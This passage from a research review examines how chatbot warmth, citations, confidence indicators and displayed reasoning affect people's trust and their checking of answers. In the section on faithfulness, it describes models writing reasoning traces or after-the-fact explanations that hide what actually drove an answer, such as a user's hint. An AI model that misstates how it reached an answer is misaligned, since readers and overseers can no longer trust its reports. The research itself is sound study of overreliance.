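The negative machine heuristic is also a poor reason to reject the false claim about ginger, because whether machines can detect emotions has no bearing on what is known about cancer. The heuristic happened to protect people here, but it could equally have led them to doubt good advice. Because the assistant gave everyone misinformation, the experiment can't show whether the conversational style made people worse at telling true from false or more trusting of everything. *The Decision to Verify* cites a relevant 2024 experiment by Anderl and colleagues, in which people found information more credible and were worse at detecting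 inaccuracies when they read it in a conversation rather than in static text like a Wikipedia article.

Sundar told McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, that conversational replies are "hyper-specific to your particular question" and so seem tailored. They may also be warmer or easier to read, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fluency, warmth or expressed confidence. It measured ratings of credibility, not decisions about treatment.

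### A warning icon and two kinds of button

Liao and Sundar also tested verification tools, which let people check within the chat whether evidence supports an answer. They compared four versions of the assistant:

- One had no verification tool.
- Another showed a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect.
- A third had a button that people had to click before they could go on.
- The last had a button that they could click or ignore.

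The icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it, which is fewer than 60 people if the four groups were of equal size.

People who click an optional button may already be suspicious, so their lower trust may not be due to the tool's result. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to click. But it would be a nuisance in a product that people use all day, and they might learn to click it without reading the result.

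The tool's task was also easier than a commercial tool's would be, because the researchers already knew that the assistant's claims were false. A commercial tool would have to detect false claims itself, and if it wrongly confirmed one, it could make that claim more convincing.

### A cheerful chatbot beside a search button

*The Decision to Verify* studied people's decisions as well as their attitudes. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 already on the screen. Each participant saw three correct chatbot answers and three wrong ones, and the researchers chose at random which questions had wrong answers.

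The researchers randomly gave each person a neutral or a warm chatbot. To keep the content the same, they had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers. Every warm answer began with "Amazing question!", included emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. The opening praises the user, so the warm answers were also slightly flattering. They were a little longer too, and people can mistake length for quality. Still, the answers differed mainly in warmth and much less in expressed confidence.

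Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.7 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.8, which is above the midpoint, so the experiment compared a very warm chatbot with a fairly warm one.

Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, click a button for a Google search or visit any other site, including other chatbots. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened, whereas participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment on hedges reported their own searches.

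The researchers had planned to use questions that search-enabled chatbots had got wrong, but newer models could answer most of them. So they wrote five of the six themselves, looking for details that chatbots get wrong. One was "Which country has the world's largest forested area per capita?" The correct answer at the time was Suriname, and the chatbot's wrong answer was French Guiana, which is a territory of France. As with Hong Kong's life expectancy, whether the answer is wrong depends on what counts as a country.

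### Most people checked every time or never

The pages people opened were either AI sources, such as other chatbots and AI search summaries, or ordinary web pages. Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 opened none, and only 54 opened them for some questions but not others. But when the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 gave answers suggesting that they checked only under certain conditions, while 33 said they always checked.

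People were no more likely to open a web page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. The chatbot's warmth made no clear difference either. Whether people opened a page depended far more on their own habits than on the question or the answer.

Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor the researchers measured. People who scored a little over one point higher on a seven-point trust scale had about 15 times lower odds of opening an ordinary web page, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Their odds of asking the chatbot a further question were 2.7 times higher, so people with high trust tended to check the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to open a web page.

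Pyae's survey found practically no link between trust and checking, perhaps because Pyae asked people about their checking, whereas *The Decision to Verify* recorded it. But participants in *The Decision to Verify* filled in the trust scale after the task, and those who had caught the chatbot making mistakes may have lowered their ratings. The extension probably also affected who took part. Most people gave up when they learned they had to install it, and those who stayed may not check as often as other people.

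### Warmth raised agreement

When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were 2.1 times as high for the warm version as for the neutral one. Under the study's statistical model, a typical person whose first answer from the chatbot was wrong would accept a wrong answer about 35% of the time from the neutral version and 53% from the warm one. The estimated increase in the odds is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from a very small increase to a nearly fourfold one.

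*The Decision to Verify* emphasises that warmth had a statistically significant effect on agreement only when the chatbot's answers were wrong. But warmth raised the odds of agreeing with right answers by almost as much, a factor of 1.9, and this effect narrowly missed significance. The two effects are too similar to show that warmth works differently on wrong answers. It more likely made people agree with the chatbot a little more whether it was right or wrong.

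If so, it is unsurprising that warmth had no significant effect on overall accuracy, since the chatbot was right only half the time. With a chatbot that is usually right, the same shift might raise accuracy, though people would still accept more of its mistakes.

The researchers suggest that when other sources contradict the chatbot, its warmth influences people without their noticing. Only seven participants mentioned its manner, and they disagreed about it. One trusted the chatbot partly because of its enthusiasm, while another complained that it was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". But people can fail to mention an influence they noticed, and the experiment did not measure unconscious effects.

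Earlier research on warmth is mixed. *The Decision to Verify* cites one study in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its advice was worse, and another in which warmth didn't make people more willing to accept a chatbot. Politeness may even help. In an experiment with a difficult quiz, people using a polite chatbot were modestly better at detecting its false answers than people using a neutral one. Politeness and enthusiasm are different forms of friendliness, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

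### Checking with another AI

The table shows how the odds of a correct final answer changed in *The Decision to Verify*. A value of 2 means the odds doubled, 1 means no change, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant effect. Every row except the first compares people who differ by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between participants.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | All questions |
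|---|---|---|---|
| Warm chatbot instead of neutral | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| More trust in chatbots | 1.7* | 0.7* | 1.1 |
| Question judged harder for the chatbot | 0.2* | 2.5* | 0.8* |
| More AI sources opened | 1.7* | 1.1 | 1.2* |
| More ordinary web pages opened | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Trusting the chatbot made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with little effect overall. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more wrong answers, but they rejected so many right ones that their overall accuracy was lower. People who felt they knew the subject were also less accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

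Opening other AI sources was associated with higher accuracy, and the researchers suggest checking with another AI as a possible strategy. But the benefit was clear only when the chatbot was already right, so a second AI seems to have confirmed correct answers more than it exposed mistakes. People who generally opened more AI sources were more accurate, but they did no better on questions where they opened more than usual, so they may simply be better at this kind of task.

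Ordinary web pages didn't help partly because, for each question, the researchers had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer in the search results. People who searched could easily find the mistake confirmed. When asked which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil, for example, the chatbot named Venezuela instead of Colombia, and a Wikipedia article ranked the two in the same wrong order. Searching seems to have worked better in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, and it is likely to help more wherever reliable pages are easy to find.

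Participants rarely used the links in the chatbot's answers, and only 1% of the ordinary web pages they opened came from those links. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) note in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* that opening sources can make reliance more appropriate, but that few people do it.

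## Sources and confidence indicators beside the answer

Readers who open a source link may discover that the chatbot is wrong, but those who only notice the link may assume that the answer is well supported. The overall effect depends on how many people open links and on what the links lead to. A confidence indicator takes less effort to read, but people have to understand what it measures.

### Explanations and links

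*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* compared links with explanations, meaning the supporting details that chatbots usually add after a "yes" or "no". In August 2024, 308 Americans answered eight questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers took the facts from children's books of curiosities and kept only questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

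Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither, and every participant saw each combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and Perplexity, an AI search engine, supplied the links. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Participants could open them, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

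The last row of the table is an estimate of how accurate people would be if nine in ten of Theta's answers were right and people followed right and wrong answers at the same rates.

| | Neither | Explanation only | Links only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers followed | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Accuracy with half the answers right | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
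| Accuracy with nine in ten right | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

When Theta gave a bare answer, people followed more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions where the wrong answer seemed more plausible. Explanations raised agreement with both. Links lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. The 6-point rise could be due to chance, but links clearly affected agreement with right and wrong answers differently.

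Links alone gave the best results with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. On these figures, explanations alone would beat links alone if more than about three-quarters of the answers were right, and explanations and links together would do better still. But when Theta was wrong, showing both also raised participants' confidence in their final answers, from 4.9 out of 7 with a bare answer to 5.6.

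Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one for every answer that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who hadn't opened a link answered correctly 24% of the time. Those who had opened one were correct only 37% of the time, even though they had a relevant page in front of them. They may have been more careful anyway, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of opening a link.

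The same researchers had earlier watched 16 people work through questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. They checked sources in 64% of the cases where ChatGPT provided them, compared with 26% in the experiment. Being watched may have made them more diligent, and many had asked ChatGPT for the sources. One participant accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board, then read a source and realised that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

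### Answers that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction. Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for the country and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. It also wrote that every mammal except the platypus gives birth to live young, then mentioned that echidnas don't.

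Participants followed 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations were contradictory and 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on links because the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random. The contradictions appeared in answers to three particular questions, which may have been easier to get right for other reasons. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people would reject a right answer because of a contradiction in its explanation.

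The researchers suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. That might help the many people who missed them here, but a false explanation may contain no contradictions.

### Links that don't support the answer

Theta's links led to good pages, but chatbots' links don't always. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the links have nothing to do with the answer. They had 303 people each ask a website that used GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, an answer came with no citations, one or five. Each citation was a small number that showed a web address when someone hovered over it.

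Some participants got valid citations, which the researchers found by running a Google search on the finished answer. Others got random citations taken from earlier participants' questions. Citations raised trust, but five citations raised it no more than one did. Random citations also raised trust, though less than valid ones.

Participants checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or about 10%. Pointing at a citation number to see the address counted as checking. Trust averaged 7.55 when people checked random citations, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Random citations therefore seem to have raised trust mainly among people who didn't check them. Checking was associated with lower trust in general, but that could be because doubtful people check more.

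Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers to nine questions, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. The text came from Google's AI search summaries and was the same for everyone. References raised both trust in the answers and willingness to share them with a friend. The effect was the same whether the references were valid, broken or invented.

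The effect was stronger among people without a college degree, and it was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions. Invalid references did no harm here, although random citations did some in the smaller study. A likely reason is that a random citation looks wrong as soon as its address appears, while an invented reference can look right until someone opens it.

Neither study separated right answers from wrong ones or measured whether people acted on them, so the extra trust may sometimes have been deserved. But both show that a link can make an answer more credible without adding any evidence. This fits the results with Theta, where several participants also wrote that links made an answer more believable. Links reduced overreliance there because they led to useful information and some people followed them.

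A system could also tell readers how well supported its answer is. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 paid online workers pairs of answers. The better answer in each pair drew on relevant documents, while the other came from the model's memory or covered only part of the topic. The workers said which answer they trusted more, then judged again after reading truthful notes about both, such as a warning that a response had "no traceable origin".

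The workers favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 of 300 with them. Some improvement was likely because the notes came close to naming the better answer. Just six workers supplied 180 of the comparisons. In the other 135 comparisons with notes, some workers preferred an answer that was clearer or more practical, and some saw no need for sources on a subjective question such as which Marvel film is best.

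### What does "85% confident" mean?

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, began with interviews. They showed eight American AI users, aged 16 to 29, designs for a chatbot that displayed its confidence beside an answer about the side effects of a medicine. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they understood "confidence" in different ways:

- the chance that the answer is right
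- the share of the answer that is accurate
- the share of the answer that comes from the cited source
- a sign that the AI has already checked the answer

Several people moved between these meanings within one interview. The differences matter when, for example, an answer contains 20 separate statements and carries the label "85%". One reader will think there is a 15% chance that the answer as a whole is wrong, another will expect three of the 20 statements to be wrong, and a third will see no reason to check anything. The probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues extracted from models had the first meaning, but readers cannot tell that from a percentage alone.

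Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because a number seemed more exact. Others objected that a number is vague if nobody explains how the system arrived at it. Many also wanted sources and used the confidence level to decide whether to read them.

### A small effect on first impressions

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least once a month. Each person studied a single screenshot of a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water the snake plant every day. There were six versions of the display:

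- no indicator
- a small label reading "high confidence" or "low confidence"
- the same words in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of the sources
- source icons with a sentence in the answer, saying either that experts agree or that few sources do

The chatbot's stated confidence did not depend on whether its answer was right. On average, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Even when the chatbot signalled low confidence, people typically thought its answer was more accurate than not. They also rated right answers only about 0.15 points higher than wrong ones.

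The type of indicator made little difference. The small label and the source icons received slightly higher trust ratings than the percentage, but ratings often didn't differ from those of people who saw no indicator. The participants had nothing to decide and couldn't click on anything, so they had little reason to study the indicators. The effects might be larger in daily use.

Next, the researchers told participants whether the answer was right and asked them to rate their trust again. Among people who had seen a confidence level, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The type of indicator no longer had a significant effect. This makes sense, because people who know whether an answer is right don't need an indicator to help them judge it. Chatbot users are seldom told this while they are deciding what to do, so the small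 effects on initial trust are a better reason to doubt these indicators than the lack of a significant effect afterwards.

Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and 0.41 points after low-confidence ones, counting right and wrong answers together. Warren and colleagues conclude that people judge confident mistakes especially harshly, and suggest that developers should prefer cautious indicators. One interviewee expected to be "very mad" about such a mistake and to stop using AI. But high confidence had also raised people's ratings beforehand, so their trust had further to fall. Zhou and colleagues' 50-round game is better evidence of lasting damage, because it tracked people's decisions after the chatbot had misled them.

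### Uncertainty about words, steps or the whole answer

A single confidence score can't show which part of an answer is doubtful. A chatbot may assign high confidence to the claim that an infection is dangerous in pregnancy but low confidence to its list of foods that carry it. Villavicencio and colleagues therefore compared confidence displays with three levels of detail in their experiment with medical questions. None of the displays made people significantly more accurate.

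For the whole answer, the model stated its uncertainty as a percentage, which appeared as a red bar. For the middle level, the model split its answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, and estimated its uncertainty about each. Participants saw these as a diagram of connected boxes, which shows how the statements relate to each other. At the finest level, the display shaded individual words in red, using the probabilities the model had given to their tokens. If a word consists of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

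word uncertainty = 1 − (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

A word made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has an uncertainty of 1 − √(0.9 × 0.4), or 40%. This number measures uncertainty about the choice of word rather than about the facts. If "begin" and "start" fit equally well, the model will give each a lower probability, even though they mean nearly the same thing. It can also give a high probability to the name of the wrong drug.

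Shading words raised agreement with the AI, and the increase did not clearly differ between right and wrong answers. The experiment doesn't show why. People may have taken the lack of shading on other words as a sign that they were correct, though the unshaded words included many mistakes.

Other studies of highlighting found the reverse. Warren and colleagues report that in an experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. In Li and Aral's experiment, marking uncertain passages in orange lowered trust and willingness to share. Also marking confident passages in green reduced the effect but didn't reverse it. The studies used different questions, displays and measures, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results, so developers can't assume that highlighting makes people more careful.

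People who saw the diagram checked less than people who saw no uncertainty. They had less than half the odds of opening a link, and they searched the web on about 25% of questions instead of 34%. One of them wrote that the AI had already summarised the key information. People who saw the diagram didn't agree with the AI more often, though, and they were less confident in their own answers.

They also searched more often when the AI was wrong (roughly 34% of questions) than when it was right (16%). The diagram may therefore have helped them decide which answers to check, even though it reduced checking overall. But it also differed from the other displays in appearance and in how the model calculated the numbers, so the level of detail may not explain the results.

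### How often do people question a chatbot?

In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, only 39 said that they never verified a chatbot's answers. Looking for more information online and reading the chatbot's sources were among the most common methods, while asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common. These answers seem to conflict with the experiments, in which most people did not open the links, but someone who rarely checks can still truthfully say that they sometimes do.

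Biswas and Lin examined 489,283 chatbot answers and the users' replies to them, from 98,007 conversations between 2023 and 2025. People had shared some of the conversations publicly, and ChatGPT users had agreed to let researchers collect the others. A language model sorted the replies. "Are you sure?" counts as checking, "The notice says Monday" counts as challenging, and carrying on without a visible objection counts as accepting.

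When an answer contained a checkable claim and the user engaged with it, 28.7% of replies checked or challenged it, which is about 22% of all replies. A human reviewer agreed with roughly nine in ten of the model's "checking or challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

Someone who opens a source or searches elsewhere, finds the answer correct and carries on counts as accepting it, so this rate doesn't measure the share of answers that people verify. The analysis leaves out the last answer in a conversation because it has no reply, even though it may be the one the user acts on. The records don't show what people believed, and the researchers didn't judge whether the answers were right, so a user's challenge may be mistaken. Asking "Are you sure?" is also a weak check because it relies on the chatbot to assess its own answer.

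The answers gave people little to inspect. About 32% contained wording that appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Correcting for the wording detector's false alarms, as measured in a small sample, lowers the 32% to about 21%. The saved data may also be missing some links that users saw. Of the Perplexity answers that seemed to cite something, 40% had no source in the saved data.

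Users were only slightly more likely to check an answer when it expressed uncertainty. After adjustment for factors such as topic and length, checking was about 10% more likely relative to accepting. The expressed uncertainty may not be the cause, because harder questions could lead to both more uncertain answers and more checking.

A minority of conversations contained much of the questioning. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged the chatbot's answer at least 71% of the time. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were nearly three times as likely to be in this group as those that began with a writing task. People who run a chatbot's code soon find out whether it works, but they can easily miss a wrong date in an essay.

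## Showing users the model's reasoning

A reasoning trace could help readers find what might be wrong with an answer, while a percentage or a shaded word can only indicate that the answer is doubtful. Readers who follow the steps may notice a wrong figure or a missing fact, even if they couldn't have worked out the answer themselves.

*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a trace from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that shows its reasoning in full. The model has to work out how much more money Betty needs for a $100 wallet if she has half the money, her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. It adds $50, $15 and $30 to get $95 and concludes that she needs $5. It then writes "Let me double-check", repeats the sum, rechecks the wording of the question and solves the problem with algebra before settling on $5.

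Many chatbots show something other than the full trace:

- A summary condenses the trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries.
- An explanation written afterwards starts from the finished answer, and the model then makes a case for it.
- A statement of intentions describes the chatbot's aims. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, give the example "I aim to be supportive and non-judgemental", which contains no steps that a reader could check.

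Cox and colleagues tested the effect of showing a chatbot's stated intentions before its advice about habits and feelings. Some participants saw these intentions in a "thinking" panel for five seconds, and others saw no panel. In one version, the chatbot promised expert guidance and evidence-based strategies, and people described it as competent and trustworthy. But the researchers had generated the advice with the same prompt in every version, so the promise was not evidence of better advice. The study measured impressions of the chatbot and did not test whether people followed bad advice.

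### Does the text match the computation?

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer, plausible if it makes sense to a reader, and useful if it helps the reader with a task, such as deciding whether to rely on the answer. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

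A model computes by operating on numbers, and it generates its reasoning trace as it would any other text. Training that rewards right answers favours traces that lead to right answers, whether or not they mention everything that influenced the result. If a user says their teacher thinks the answer is C, the model could choose C for that reason but write a trace that derives C from the facts and never mentions the teacher.

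Explanations that a model writes after answering can also be unfaithful. When Anthropic's researchers examined how Claude added 36 and 59, they found one internal path that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude instead described the method taught in schools, in which you add the ones and carry the 1.

How much it matters whether displayed reasoning is faithful depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader can check the arithmetic about Betty's wallet however the model arrived at $5, but needs a faithful record to find out whether the teacher's remark influenced the model. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) ask only whether displayed reasoning helps people judge an answer, and don't assume that it records the model's computation. The experiments below also test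 whether displayed reasoning helps people judge answers.

### A fact that only the human knows

Even a faithful trace can't take account of a fact the model never had, such as an allergy the patient didn't mention. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people still use such knowledge after reading the AI's reasoning.

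The 752 participants played hiring managers. For each of 40 candidates, they predicted whether the candidate should be hired, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. They could consult ten past hiring decisions, and each correct prediction earned 7.5 cents. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both saw ratings of the candidate's education and experience. In the last 20, participants also saw a rating for "personality fit", and the researchers told them the AI didn't have it.

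The missing rating, personality fit, had the largest weight in the formula that determined the right decisions. Its weight was 1.5, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education. The researchers chose these weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people who lacked the personality rating and less accurate than people who had it.

One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". Another saw brief reasoning with one line of argument, and a third saw extensive reasoning with three lines of argument that all led to the same recommendation.

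| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, without the third rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with the third rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from having the third rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Showing the AI's reasoning raised participants' agreement with it by about 4 percentage points when they knew something important that the AI didn't. Without the third rating, the increases were smaller, and the one for brief reasoning narrowly missed statistical significance. Chen and colleagues call agreement "trust", but it is closer to reliance. Their measure also includes rounds in which participants had already made the same choice as the AI on their own.

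People in all three groups used the extra rating to improve their decisions, but those who saw reasoning improved less. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. But some of the difference may be due to the reasoning groups' higher starting point. The gain is the difference between the first 20 rounds and the last 20, and the reasoning had made people slightly more accurate in the first 20, when following the AI was usually wise. The reasoning groups also had more trouble departing from the AI later.

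Brief and extensive reasoning had much the same effect. Steyvers and colleagues had found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, but here a single line of argument was enough. Shortening the displayed reasoning may therefore do little to prevent overreliance.

### False trust

In the hiring experiment, people had a reason to overrule the AI. Palod and colleagues, by contrast, studied people who had little basis for judging an answer except what the AI showed them. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

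DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of each person's eight problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Each of five groups, with 25 people apiece, saw a different display:

- the answer alone
- the answer with the full trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace
- the answer with an argument in its favour, written afterwards by another model
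- the answer with arguments for and against it, also written afterwards

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of answers judged right that were in fact wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged right ÷ all answers judged right

Despite its name, false trust counts people's judgments rather than their attitudes. It also depends on how often the AI is wrong. People with the full trace accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. If 50 of 100 answers are wrong, someone with those rates accepts 37.5 right answers and 27 wrong ones on average, so false trust is 27 ÷ 64.5, or 42%. If only 10 are wrong, the same person accepts 67.5 right answers and 5.4 wrong ones, and false trust is 5.4 ÷ 72.9, or 7%. False trust falls because there are fewer mistakes to accept, even though the person is no better at spotting them.

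The table also gives the ratio of the first two columns, and its last column repeats the calculation for an AI that is wrong one time in ten.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio | False trust in the experiment | False trust if one in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 | 47.3% | 9.1% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 | 41.9% | 7.4% |
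| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.3 | 43.6% | 7.9% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 | 43.9% | 8.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 | 40.9% | 7.1% |

Someone who accepted answers at random would have a false trust of 50% in this experiment. The rate was barely lower among people who saw only the answer, and lower still in every other group.

Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but their table shows a decrease. People accepted 54% of wrong answers with or without traces, and traces made them accept more right answers. Of the displays tested, only the argument in favour raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as ordinary explanations did in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*.

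Showing users arguments for and against an answer worked best when the answer was wrong. These arguments also reveal the weakness of one-sided explanations, because a model can argue against almost any answer, including a correct one. For one correct calculus answer, the case against it mostly listed mistakes someone could have made, such as getting −1 from a step that gives 1. The reader still had to work out whether the AI had made any of them.

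People judged about 60% of answers correctly with either the full trace or the two-sided arguments, but the two formats tied only because half the answers were wrong. If nine in ten had been right and people had behaved the same way, they would have judged about 72% correctly with the trace and 66% with the arguments. A person who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers might still prefer the arguments. All these comparisons are uncertain because each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgments. The 7-point difference in wrong answers accepted between the two-sided arguments and the answer alone could easily be due to chance.

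Participants also said that 83% of the one-sided explanations and 57% of the full traces helped them understand how the model reached its answer. But a different model had written the one-sided explanations, with instructions to argue that the answer was correct, so they couldn't have shown how DeepSeek-R1 reached it. People seem to have treated a clear argument for the answer as an account of how the model reached it.

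### Mistakes planted in the reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in a model's displayed reasoning to test whether people notice them. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by the model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

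Some of the reasoning had no errors, and the rest had one of three kinds. For omissions, the researchers removed a step that the verdict depended on. In contradictions, one step conflicted with another. In hallucinations, the reasoning included a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

| | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust in the system |
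|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reasoning | 15.5% | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.4 | 2.2 |

Readers can't see a missing step on the page as they can an invented detail. Omissions were also the most common error the researchers found in reasoning that six models had written without interference. Some participants may have noticed a gap but thought the missing step too obvious to state, so people may overlook fewer real flaws than the experiment suggests. On the other hand, the researchers asked every participant directly whether there was an error, which ordinary chatbots don't do.

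People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who had read clean reasoning, but those who reported one trusted it much less (2.0 compared with 3.1). Noticing the error may have lowered their trust, but people who disliked the verdict may also have looked harder for faults. When the verdict differed from the one in the researchers' source, 27% of participants reported an error in clean reasoning, compared with 4% when the two matched. Those 27% may have been right, since reasoning that leads to a wrong verdict presumably contains an error.

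Park and colleagues also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged version and "definitely" and "it is evident that" in the confident one. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases with the hedged tone, 47.0% with the original wording and 40.5% with the confident tone. Agreement and trust hardly changed, so asking participants only about trust would not have revealed the effect.

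These percentages seem to include the clean reasoning, because the average for the three kinds of planted error alone would be about 58%. Part of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. But the effect was largest for omissions, so the confident tone probably made people miss some real errors. Moral verdicts are also hard to check against an outside source, and people may read reasoning about a sum or a medicine differently.

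### Reading a trace to find errors

Most participants in these experiments were lay people reading quickly. An expert or an auditor, whose job is to find out why an answer is wrong, has more to gain from a trace because it can show which step went wrong, which the answer alone can't.

Lim and colleagues provide some evidence that readers can find the faulty step in a model's reasoning. They planted errors in the reasoning OpenAI's GPT-5 gave for arithmetic, logic and factual questions, then showed the reasoning in six formats to 50 people recruited in university classes. The table shows how often participants picked out the faulty step, how often they reported an error in correct reasoning, and which format they liked best overall.

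| Format | Found the planted error | False alarms | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Series of smaller questions | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Steps with the result of a majority vote | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then steps | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

The plainest reasoning did best on both measures, while people shown the most popular format missed many errors and reported others that weren't there. A company that chose its display by asking users what they liked might therefore pick one that makes them worse at spotting errors.

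The task was easier than a real audit. Participants saw the same problem in all six formats, some with errors and some without, so they could compare a wrong version with a right one. The reasoning also averaged only about four steps. Each person checked just one problem for errors, so the percentages are based on few judgments. The study supports the idea that people can check traces, but it doesn't show how well experts would do so, because the participants weren't professional auditors.

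Auditors could use other models to help, but those models, like people, have the most trouble detecting omissions. Park and colleagues asked six models to find the planted errors, and all six did worst on omissions, catching between 30% and 68% of them. Asking specifically about omissions raised detection to 90% but also produced false alarms on half of the reasoning that had no planted errors.

Length is another obstacle. Felder and colleagues cite a small DeepSeek model whose traces on mathematical questions average more than 15,000 tokens. Their software, ReTrace, divides a trace into phases, such as a first solution and later checks, and summarises each one. Readers can click a phase to see the original text. Eighteen people each studied three traces, one as plain text and two as interactive diagrams. They generally found the diagrams easier to work with, and 17 preferred a diagram to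 the plain text.

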